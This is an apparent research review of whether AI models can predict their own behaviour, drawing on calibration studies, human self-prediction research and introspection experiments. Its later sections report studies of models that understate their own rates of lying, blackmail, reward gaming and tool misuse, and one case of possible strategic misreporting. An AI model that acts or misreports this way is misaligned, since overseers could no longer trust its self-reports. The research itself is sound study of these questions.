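Song tested reviewers directly on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed every piece both in the session that had produced it and in new sessions where it could see only the finished work. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed the pieces, for a total of 900 sessions.

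Starting a new session made little difference. Song scored reviews with F1, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining reviews helped more. One review by Claude in a new session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

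The other reviewer may have done better because it was more skilled at reviewing, rather than because it was a different model. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored no higher than Claude. An independent but careless checker can be as bad as one that shares the maker's faults. In the invented example, sharing half the errors led the checker to accept 52.5% of wrong predictions. If a checker accepted the same percentage through independent lapses, a pass would be equally weak evidence that a prediction was right.

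Independence matters more with two checkers. If each accepts 52.5% of wrong predictions and their lapses are independent, both will accept only about 28%. If they share the same half of the maker's errors, both will accept about 46%.

The reviewers in Song's experiment found partly different errors. When Claude reviewed the same work in two separate sessions, 52.2% of the errors found in either session were found in both. The overlap between Claude and the other models was 37–46%. The large difference between Claude's own two reviews suggests that many of its misses were random, and a second review by the same model can catch some of those.

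The experiment may underestimate how much a different reviewer would help an agent that is checking itself. The errors were planted, so Claude had not necessarily made them and may have had no particular blind spot for them. The 42.7% also needs replication before anyone relies on it, because the files for Claude's reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run after finding that most of its text appeared in the script that had written the files.

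### Twenty-five models describe themselves

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked whether models' descriptions of their own habits match what they do. Earlier studies had used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times.

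The answers were very consistent. They fell into five traits, and the models' scores hardly changed between sets of runs. To check whether the scores were accurate, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three model judges rated all of them on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

The people and the judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The self-reports were systematically unreliable, as the models described themselves in nearly the same way each time. Checking those descriptions against one another would therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

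The model judges shared some of the error in the models' self-reports on one trait, responsiveness, which is Contreras's term for how well a model adapts to a request and engages with it. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. An engineer who had used only model judges would have thought that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The self-reports and model judges agreed even though no judge rated a model from its own developer, and the agreement remained after Contreras controlled for the length and formatting of the responses.

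This result is fragile because it comes from only 25 models. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.042) in a single test with no correction for the number of traits, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. For the other four traits, the judges' ratings showed no clear relation to the self-reports. On responsiveness, the judges may have picked up something real that the human raters missed, since the human raters agreed only modestly with one another about individual responses.

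The wider gap between self-report and behaviour doesn't depend on whether we trust people or judges. Contreras also measured verbosity without relying on anyone's ratings, by counting the words in each response. Models that described themselves as more verbose did not reliably write more (correlation 0.12, uncertainty range −0.23 to 0.47).

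## Whether agents learn from their record of self-predictions

An engineer could show each model that Contreras tested how many words it actually writes, just as a programmer can open her log. But the model and the programmer will form better expectations only if the record preserves what they originally expected and they use it when making their next forecast. People often fail to keep such a record and to use it. Language models can have a complete transcript in their context, so experiments on them show how much an accurate record helps on its own.

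### Knowing that you always run late

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people believe that their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. For example, academics who carry a full briefcase home on Friday often expect to finish everything by Monday, even though they know they have never got past the first job or two.

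*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the fallacy in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for three completion dates: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

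| Forecast | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all went well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 4 of 37 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 11 of 37 |
| If all went badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 18 of 37 |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so they understate the delay.

These students knew something about themselves, since those who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between their best estimates and the actual times was 0.77, but about 70% of the best estimates were too early. Imagining the worst reduced this bias, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days because some students now predicted dates that were too late.

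*Backward planning* reports that later work has found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. Forgetting can't fully explain it, because students in a classroom survey told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected.

When the researchers asked people to think aloud while predicting, people mostly described how the coming task would unfold. A person who does this may never think about past tasks, and if she does, she has to decide which ones are similar enough to count. She can also explain away each failure. For example, an academic may blame last weekend's unfinished work on his in-laws' visit and conclude that he will get everything done this weekend because they are staying at their own home.

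His explanation may be true and still mislead him. Suppose ten unrelated things could each ruin a weekend, each with a 10% chance. At least one will happen on 65% of weekends. If he knows the in-laws are away, that rules out one of the ten, but the chance that something else ruins the weekend is still 61%. He can have a different, honest excuse every week, and his record will still be the best guide to the next weekend.

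In another of the five studies, the researchers told some participants to connect their relevant past experiences with the current prediction, and their optimistic bias disappeared. This is good evidence that people can use their record when told to. It doesn't show that they became better at telling a quick job from a slow one, since a bias can also disappear if everyone predicts a later date.

Outsiders made more use of past experience without being told to. They also overestimated how long other people would take, so asking a colleague may replace one bias with its opposite.

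### Remembering what you predicted

The academic with the briefcase remembers that his earlier forecasts failed, but *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) found that people can forget even that. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's coming visit to China or the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their estimates or, if they couldn't remember one, to give the estimate they would have made at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

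When students thought an event had happened, about three quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. This shift was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), though chance could just about explain that difference. When they thought an event had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving it a lower probability than they had, which is weak evidence of a shift.

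The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers show how much this could distort a track record. On those lines, a student who had forecast 50% remembered it as 72.5% if she believed the event had happened and as 38.5% if she believed it hadn't. Suppose she gave 50% to every event and half of them happened. Her actual Brier score would be 0.25, which anyone could get without knowing anything about Nixon, but her remembered forecasts would score a better 0.11. They would also rank every event that happened above every event that didn't. Individual memories were noisier than the fitted lines, so few people would remember their forecasts this favorably, but a longer record with the same bias would make the false impression of skill more convincing.

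People whose forecasts always look roughly right in retrospect are seldom surprised, so they have little reason to revise anything. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence notes that analysts rarely appear very surprised by events they have been following.

The same distortion affects what people remember about their own knowledge, which is more relevant to a self-model than Nixon's travels are. In an experiment described in a review by Blank and colleagues, people who learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia later remembered having been more confident of that answer than they had been.

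In five studies published in 2010, Tom Meyvis, Rebecca Ratner and Jonathan Levav examined people's predictions of how they would feel about events such as a Super Bowl defeat, a presidential election or an important purchase. The predictions were wrong, and people later remembered them as closer to what they had felt than they had been. The researchers concluded that people start from their current feelings when they try to recall their predictions. Those who misremembered most were least likely to adjust their next prediction, and reminding people of their actual predictions helped them learn. This is the most direct evidence that bad memory for self-predictions keeps a self-model from improving, although the outcomes were also self-reported.

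### When the self-model fills in the gaps

In these experiments, knowing the outcome distorted memory of the forecast. A person's self-model may also distort her memory of what she did, as in the example of the lost keys. Mazor and colleagues proposed in 2026 that people combine a faint memory with their expectations of themselves, roughly according to Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the programmer thinks she finishes 80% of her jobs on time, when she really finishes half. Months later she faintly remembers each job, and her memory of whether it was late is right 70% of the time. If she remembers a job as late, she compares 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "on time" with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for "late", and concludes that there is a 63% chance it was on time. If she remembers it as on time, the chance is 90%. Her best guess is therefore "on time" for every job. Even if she averages the probabilities instead of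 counting her guesses, she gets 77%, so her estimate hardly changes.

Each of these reconstructions is reasonable on its own. Her general habits are evidence about what happened to any one job, so a good self-model would help her reconstruct it. Her mistake is to use the reconstructed answers to test the self-model that helped produce them, because this counts her opinion of herself twice. The faint memories alone would have been a better test, since half of them point to lateness and only 38% should if she finished 80% of her jobs on time. But people may have no way to consult a memory before their expectations have influenced it.

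Some of the clearest evidence comes from brain injury. Mazor and colleagues describe B.E., a shopkeeper who used to earn extra money doing stocktakes for other shops. After an operation on an aneurysm, he repeatedly "remembered" recent stocktakes, often at shops where he had never worked. Healthy people who divide money with a partner in a game later overestimate how much they gave away, even when experimenters pay them to be accurate, mostly because they forget their selfish decisions. This forgetting fits the proposal, but people could also forget selfish decisions out of embarrassment.

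Separating memory from reconstruction is also hard in the laboratory. Someone who correctly says she turned right in a maze may remember the turn or be working out what she would have done.

### What a written record repairs

The usual advice is to write predictions down before the outcome is known. The essay *Hindsight bias* gives this advice and quotes Fischhoff's 1982 warning that people who underestimate past surprises subject their hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests".

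A dated forecast keeps the outcome from changing the programmer's memory of what she expected. If she also writes down what will count as success and later records the result, she doesn't have to reconstruct either from memory. The experiments on feelings suggest that keeping such records can help people learn.

A record of past predictions helps much less with the planning fallacy, since Buehler's students already knew that they usually finished late. The programmer can read an accurate log and still decide that each missed deadline was a special case. She might do better to write the reason next to each one and count how often any special reason turned up. Before the next job, she can start from that count and ask what makes this job different.

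### Language models with a perfect record

In their experiment with nine paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues kept every earlier offer, decision, submission and result in the text that the model read before its next forecast, so it did not have to rely on memory. They also told the model that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more careful afterwards. Buehler's participants had needed similar prompting to use their past experience.

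Models earned a dollar for each correct solution and lost a dollar for each wrong one. The researchers took tasks that all their original models could solve and tasks that none of them could, and arranged the two kinds in all 512 possible sequences of nine. A model that accepted every task would therefore break even across all the sequences.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline contracts. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned almost nothing. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

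They did this without becoming much better at recognising which tasks they could do. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Subtracting ten points from every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged, so general overconfidence does not affect it.

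Greater caution can still increase earnings if the model already has some discrimination. Suppose it accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest and succeeds on 70% of those. It then earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered, whereas accepting everything would have earned nothing. Most of the improvement that Barkan and colleagues observed came from greater caution. The AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones.

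The limited evidence partly excuses how little the models revised their estimates. By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted every contract would have seen about four failures in eight. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would do at least that badly in about 6% of such runs, so the record was a reason to lower an estimate of 80%, but hardly to abandon it. Models also learned nothing about the contracts they declined, so an agent that becomes cautious gets less evidence about whether its caution is justified.

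### Before, during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have seen how the work is going. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs to fix. After each command, up to a limit of 70, the model had to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding.

Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Then their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they went on to fail as well, and the improvement disappeared. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models that reason at length before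 answering did no better than the rest.

Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates before and after the work on their 100 code repairs. They also asked a further set of reviewers to hunt for bugs before giving an estimate:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the work, in points | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overestimate after the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
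| Overestimate after a bug hunt | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work, when they had less information. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help any of the models. One possible reason is that a tidy patch is reassuring. On a change to the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the programmer would need to know an exact setting name. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

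Estimates made during the work show that calibration can improve without the estimates getting better at separating successes from failures. Observers built on Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average estimate of 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Since 27% of the repairs succeeded, the average moved closer to the success rate and then fell below it. But the estimates fell about as much for repairs that worked as for those that failed, and the AUROC went from 0.62 to 0.52. An agent that simply lowered its estimate as time passed would have produced much the same averages.

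### Is the agent wiser or just gloomier?

The bug hunts reduced overconfidence in all three models. To find out why, Kaddour and colleagues checked how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't.

With GPT-5.2-Codex they fell by 11 and 12 points respectively. The reviewers had become more pessimistic about everything, as the thesis students did when they imagined the worst. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews gave much better calibration than the bug hunt, with an average gap between confidence and success of 1 point instead of 30. The gap would probably be larger on new tasks if the researchers fitted the correction to the same 100 results, but the comparison shows that the bug hunt did nothing for the reviewers' confidence estimates that a formula couldn't do.

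Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The larger drops on bad patches may mean that these reviewers found real faults. But neither difference was statistically significant, so a larger experiment could still show that they too had just lowered their estimates whether or not a patch was good.

A manager can use the record to correct for general optimism, as with the programmer's 80% forecasts, but if an agent rates good and bad patches alike, its ratings can't warn the manager about a particular patch. The much stronger models released since these experiments may do better. However, among the models that Barkan and colleagues tested on 1,140 short Python tasks, only the Claude family showed signs that more capable models were better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't.

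### Training on realised outcomes

If an agent makes poor use of a record it reads, developers can use the record to train the agent. Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at each step. After each attempt, the software scored the stated confidence, gave a higher reward for a lower Brier score, and adjusted the model to earn more reward. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards, and a comparison version that was rewarded for completing tasks and stating its confidence in a readable form, but not for the accuracy of that confidence.

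Calibration improved. Over all steps, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, while the comparison version didn't improve. But most of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts tend to take more steps. The untrained model's average confidence was 47.5%, and the trained versions' averages were between 8% and 16%.

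The Brier scores show the same thing. They fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range that a forecaster would have scored by knowing only the overall success rate and predicting it at every step.

There was also a real but smaller gain in discrimination. AUROC, measured over the first three steps of an attempt, rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The comparison version reached 0.71, an increase that could be chance. Among the tenth of early steps where the model was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model's forecasts improved even though it completed about as many tasks as before.

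Hathidara then asked whether the trained model was recognising easy tasks or noticing when one attempt at a task was going better than another. To remove differences in difficulty, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. None of the four versions clearly improved on this comparison. The model had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail at, but it could still tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task only somewhat better than by guessing. Few tasks had both successes and failures, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

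This is learning from a record of self-predictions, but software, not the agent, reviewed the record. The software stored the forecasts, scored the outcomes and made the correction, which avoided the faulty memory and excuses that stop people from learning from their predictions. However, the agent needs someone else to decide what counts as success, and to keep supplying results if its abilities or its work change.

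It is uncertain how far the improvement carries over. Hathidara used the same method to retrain the model in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The retrained model was better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over whole games. The experiment couldn't establish whether the early gain came from scoring the forecasts or from getting the model to state them more consistently. With a model twice the size in ALFWorld, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance. In a live version of the shopping task, the model succeeded in 0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after, too few successes to measure anything. An engineer who moves such an agent to a new kind of work should therefore expect to collect outcomes there and train it again.

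## Whether accurate self-prediction shows knowledge of oneself

After Hathidara's training, a small model was better at recognising which household chores it would fail at. But if any small model would have failed at the same chores, the trained model had learned about chores rather than about itself. A programmer who gives a badly documented database job a 30% chance of success may likewise be right only because everyone struggles with such jobs.

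### What the baseline has to match

Comparing her forecasts with an outside baseline can separate these cases, because the baseline is a forecast made without consulting her. The right baseline depends on what she claims. If she claims that her self-model captures how she differs from other programmers, her forecasts have to beat a forecast for programmers in general. If she claims privileged access, meaning information about herself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks, they have to beat the forecasts of a colleague who has read everything she has read. For example, if her log shows that she is unusually slow with databases, that fact could help her beat the general forecast but not the colleague's, because the colleague has read the log too.

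Correlations make the comparison exact. Let s be her forecasts, b the baseline's forecasts and y the results, and write r_sy for the correlation between her forecasts and the results, and so on. The partial correlation measures how well her forecasts track the part of the results that the baseline leaves unexplained:

(r_sy − r_sb r_by) / √((1 − r_sb²)(1 − r_by²))

Suppose her forecasts correlate with the results at 0.5 and the baseline's at 0.7. If her forecasts also correlate with the baseline's at 0.7, the partial correlation between her forecasts and the results, controlling for the baseline's, is 0.02, and she has added almost nothing. If they correlate with the baseline's at only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.51, and she knows a good deal that the baseline doesn't capture. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, so nobody could distinguish them using her track record alone.

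Her forecasts can be correct and useful even if the partial correlation is near zero. "People are usually late, so I will probably be late" is a sound inference, and its conclusion is about her. But she could have drawn the same conclusion about a stranger, so if she does turn out to be late, that isn't evidence that she understands how she differs from other people.

### Good judges of other people

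People typically think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. They can't all be right, but the error could come from being too cynical about their peers or too charitable to themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, compared both kinds of prediction with what people did. In one study, 83% of students predicted they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale, and on average the students expected 56% of their peers to buy one. In the end, 43% did. The students overestimated their peers' generosity by 13 percentage points and their own by 40.

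The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people generally predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. Epley and Dunning traced part of the error in self-prediction to how people use base rates, the proportions of people who usually act in a given way. People consult base rates when predicting others but resist applying them to themselves, much as Buehler's students disregarded their own history of late work.

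People's predictions can show self-knowledge even when they are wrong on average, though. Suppose that 83 of 100 students predict they will buy a flower and only 43 of them do, while the other 17 correctly predict that they won't. The 83% forecast is far too high, but no estimate for the typical student could have identified those 17. Epley and Dunning reported a similar pattern in 2006. People's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about others, but they correlated better with the differences between individuals.

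Who knows best also depends on the trait. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Simine Vazire, 165 people rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. Vazire compared the ratings with behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, which others find hard to see. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where people badly want to think well of themselves. Everyone judged extraversion about equally well. So the programmer may be the best judge of how anxious deadlines make her but a poor judge of how clever her code is, and judging one trait accurately wouldn't show that she could be trusted on another.

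### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a similar contest between language models. They recorded how a model answered many short prompts, then finetuned it (trained it further on examples) to answer hypothetical questions about its own responses, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. They also trained a second model in the same way on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time.

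If Llama had only learned a set of facts from its training examples, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour about as well after training on the same examples. It did not, so Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama had some privileged access to its own behaviour. When they changed a model's behaviour with more finetuning, its self-predictions moved towards the new behaviour. Models' predictions of their own behaviour were also better calibrated than other models' predictions of it.

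The method worked only on simple tasks. It failed when the model had to predict properties of long responses, and the training didn't carry over to related abilities such as recognising its own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) add in *Self-Interpretability* that a model could predict the second character of its response by silently working out the response and reading off that character. An outsider can't easily do that with someone else's mind, but it is a narrow kind of self-knowledge, because a model can find out what it would answer without knowing anything about why.

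### How similar the rival is

Llama might also have beaten GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior because GPT-4o is a different model. Two models with different training data will generalize differently from the same examples, and Llama's generalizations are more likely to fit Llama. Similarly, if the programmer predicts her own taste in code better than a stranger can, she may be looking inward, or her general ideas about good code may happen to match her taste. Comparing her with an identical twin who had the same education would be a fairer test.

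*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure directly whether it gives "the cats are asleep" a higher probability than "the cats is asleep". They can also ask it which sentence is better English. If a model could use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

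Across 294 pairs of sentences on which the models or methods disagreed, models that were more alike predicted one another better, but no model had an extra advantage in predicting itself. A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities at no more than 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, had the same result, including on nonsense sentences with no correct continuation.

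This shows that a model predicting its own behavior better than a dissimilar model does is weak evidence of introspection. It doesn't show that Binder and colleagues' models lacked privileged access, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and they accept that larger or closed models might do better.

A comparison model can also be too similar to the model being tested. Even if a model had perfect access to its own probabilities, its answers would fit an exact copy's probabilities just as well as its own, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that it had no self-knowledge. Only items on which the two models differ can reveal an advantage, and very similar models differ on few items.

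*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how far similarity between models can account for accurate explanations. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model then scored each description from 0 to 100 against a standard one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another family, scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers translated the patterns into a form it could read. Li and colleagues take the target's lead over Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B as evidence of privileged access, but they also found that models explain a target better the more similar they are to it. Since Llama-3-8B did as well as the target, an engineer could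 learn as much from a close relative as from the model itself.

### Reading the thermometer

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a definition under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Song, Lederman and colleagues were replying to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then infer its own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Comşa and Shanahan would call a correct answer introspection, in a lightweight sense, if the temperature had helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues compare the model to a man whose temperature is taken while he sleeps and who is shown the thermometer when he wakes.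 He can say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

The researchers asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When the researchers compared only clearly low and clearly high settings, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentences.

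The models evidently based their answers on the style of the text. But it is odd to expect a model to detect temperature, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network's only evidence is the words already chosen, which an outsider can read too. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can detect states that the network computes itself.

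### Twelve models predict their own conduct

Instead of relying on a single rival, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used several controls at once. They tested six small and mid-size models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes twelve entries. Their nine evaluations covered:

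- demographic bias
- factual accuracy
- abandoning correct answers when a user objects
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and similar acts in invented workplaces
- breaking policy as an airline's customer service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to human staff

Each evaluation has many conditions. In the one where a user objects to a correct answer, for example, each academic subject is a condition, and the rate is how often the model gives in. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. The score therefore measures how well a model can predict where it is most likely to give in. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, and received no credit. The average rates of other models predicted Llama's measured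 rates with a correlation of 0.37.

The main results, averaged over models and evaluations, were:

| Information provided | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Someone else's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | +0.19 | not asked | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst) |
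| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models about themselves) |

More information helped a model predict its own behaviour. But when shown the exact questions, it predicted no better when asked about "you" than when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Given the uncertainty range, any advantage from asking about "you" is at most 0.03. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which can be calculated without asking any model for a prediction, was a better predictor than any of these answers, at +0.53.

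The +0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, which removes random errors that a single model's answers still contain. Comparing it with a single model's score is therefore unfair, and doesn't show that other models predict a model's behaviour better than it does itself. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. The answers fitted the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and the others' at +0.25. This also deals with the worry that a model asked about AI agents in general might be using information about itself. If it were, and that information was useful, its answers should have fitted its own behaviour noticeably better than the others'.

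Models also gained no special advantage from reading their own records. On a separate set of conditions used for development, Blandfort and Pawar had models read one another's measured histories and predict the rest. Models scored +0.24 when they read their own history and +0.25 when they read another model's. An agent can therefore learn from its record of outcomes, but on this evidence another model could learn as much from the same record.

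#### Whether there was anything to know

If all models behaved alike, general knowledge would be enough, and no test could detect knowledge specific to one of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. They took r, the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The model-specific share is then

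1 − (r/c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for factual accuracy, because models do poorly on the same subjects, but about 97% for breaking airline policy. A model's failure to predict its own factual accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

But the airline evaluations are also among the hardest to interpret. Each had only seven test conditions, and the models were given only the opening of a long conversation, so they may have failed because they couldn't predict the rest. The evaluation of demographic bias is better evidence. It had 33 conditions, the models were given everything that defined each case, and about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model. Predictions scored +0.26 whether the models were asked about "you" or about AI agents in general.

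There was one possible sign of self-knowledge. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, predictions made with the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, and the uncertainty range excluded zero. This could reflect a little self-knowledge or, equally, a general skill at reading the questions that the other models' average did not capture.

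#### The flattering "you"

Saying "you" did change how much misconduct the models predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave higher estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs a new test, but they had predicted before seeing the results that models would understate their own rates, and the models did.

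The models show the same bias as Epley and Dunning's students. But people's biased predictions about themselves still gave some information about how individuals differ, while the models' predictions gave hardly any.

The wording of the answers suggests one reason. In an experiment on phrasing, 72% of individual answers to the question about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents. A model tended to state a policy ("I would not") when asked what it would do, and to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In Moran's terms, the models seem to have answered a deliberative question when the researchers were asking a theoretical one. If so, the zeros aren't quite forecasts, but they will still mislead anyone who relies on them as forecasts.

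Some answers may also be deliberately misleading. When Blandfort and Pawar spelled out that the behaviour was choosing wrong answers for points, Gemini's average estimate of how often it would do so fell from 75% to zero. They acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

#### How far the result reaches

A correlation across conditions ignores the overall level. A model could correctly predict that it gives in to users less than other models do, and still score zero because it can't predict on which subjects it gives in most. But the average errors are little evidence of such self-knowledge. With only a description, estimates missed the measured rates by 25 points when the question was about "you" and by 27 when it was about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, they missed by 23 and 24.

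Frontier models' plain self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, but the uncertainty range for the difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is quite possible. On some evaluations, the safest frontier models misbehaved too rarely to test their predictions. A model that recognised an evaluation may also have behaved better there than it would elsewhere. The study used only public evaluations and low reasoning effort.

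They had fixed 13 expectations before scoring the final test. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures further weakens the case for self-knowledge. In the development data, models had seemed to know themselves better on factual accuracy and tool misuse, but this advantage disappeared in the final test.

### Teaching a model about itself

Perhaps models lack self-knowledge only because nobody has trained them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Among other things, they measured each model's tendency to say yes, meaning how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". Models differ a good deal in this tendency, so a model can't predict its own well from general knowledge.

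Training improved the predictions but also changed the models. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B's predictions of this tendency correlated with its behaviour at 0.46. After training, the correlation was 0.74 or 0.93, depending on whether the researchers used its behaviour from before or after training. The two correlations differed because training had shifted the tendency by about 27 percentage points on average. Gemma shifted by only 5 points, and its two correlations were nearly equal. A model trained on its record may therefore give a good description of itself as it was before training. To be accurate, its prediction must be true of the model that the training produces, which is the fixed-point condition again.

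Training can also make a model easier to predict in general. On the evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the other models' average behaviour predicted it better too, by 0.12. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. This remainder was positive for all four models, so the training did teach them something about themselves, but it brought no consistent improvement on factual accuracy or on giving in to users.

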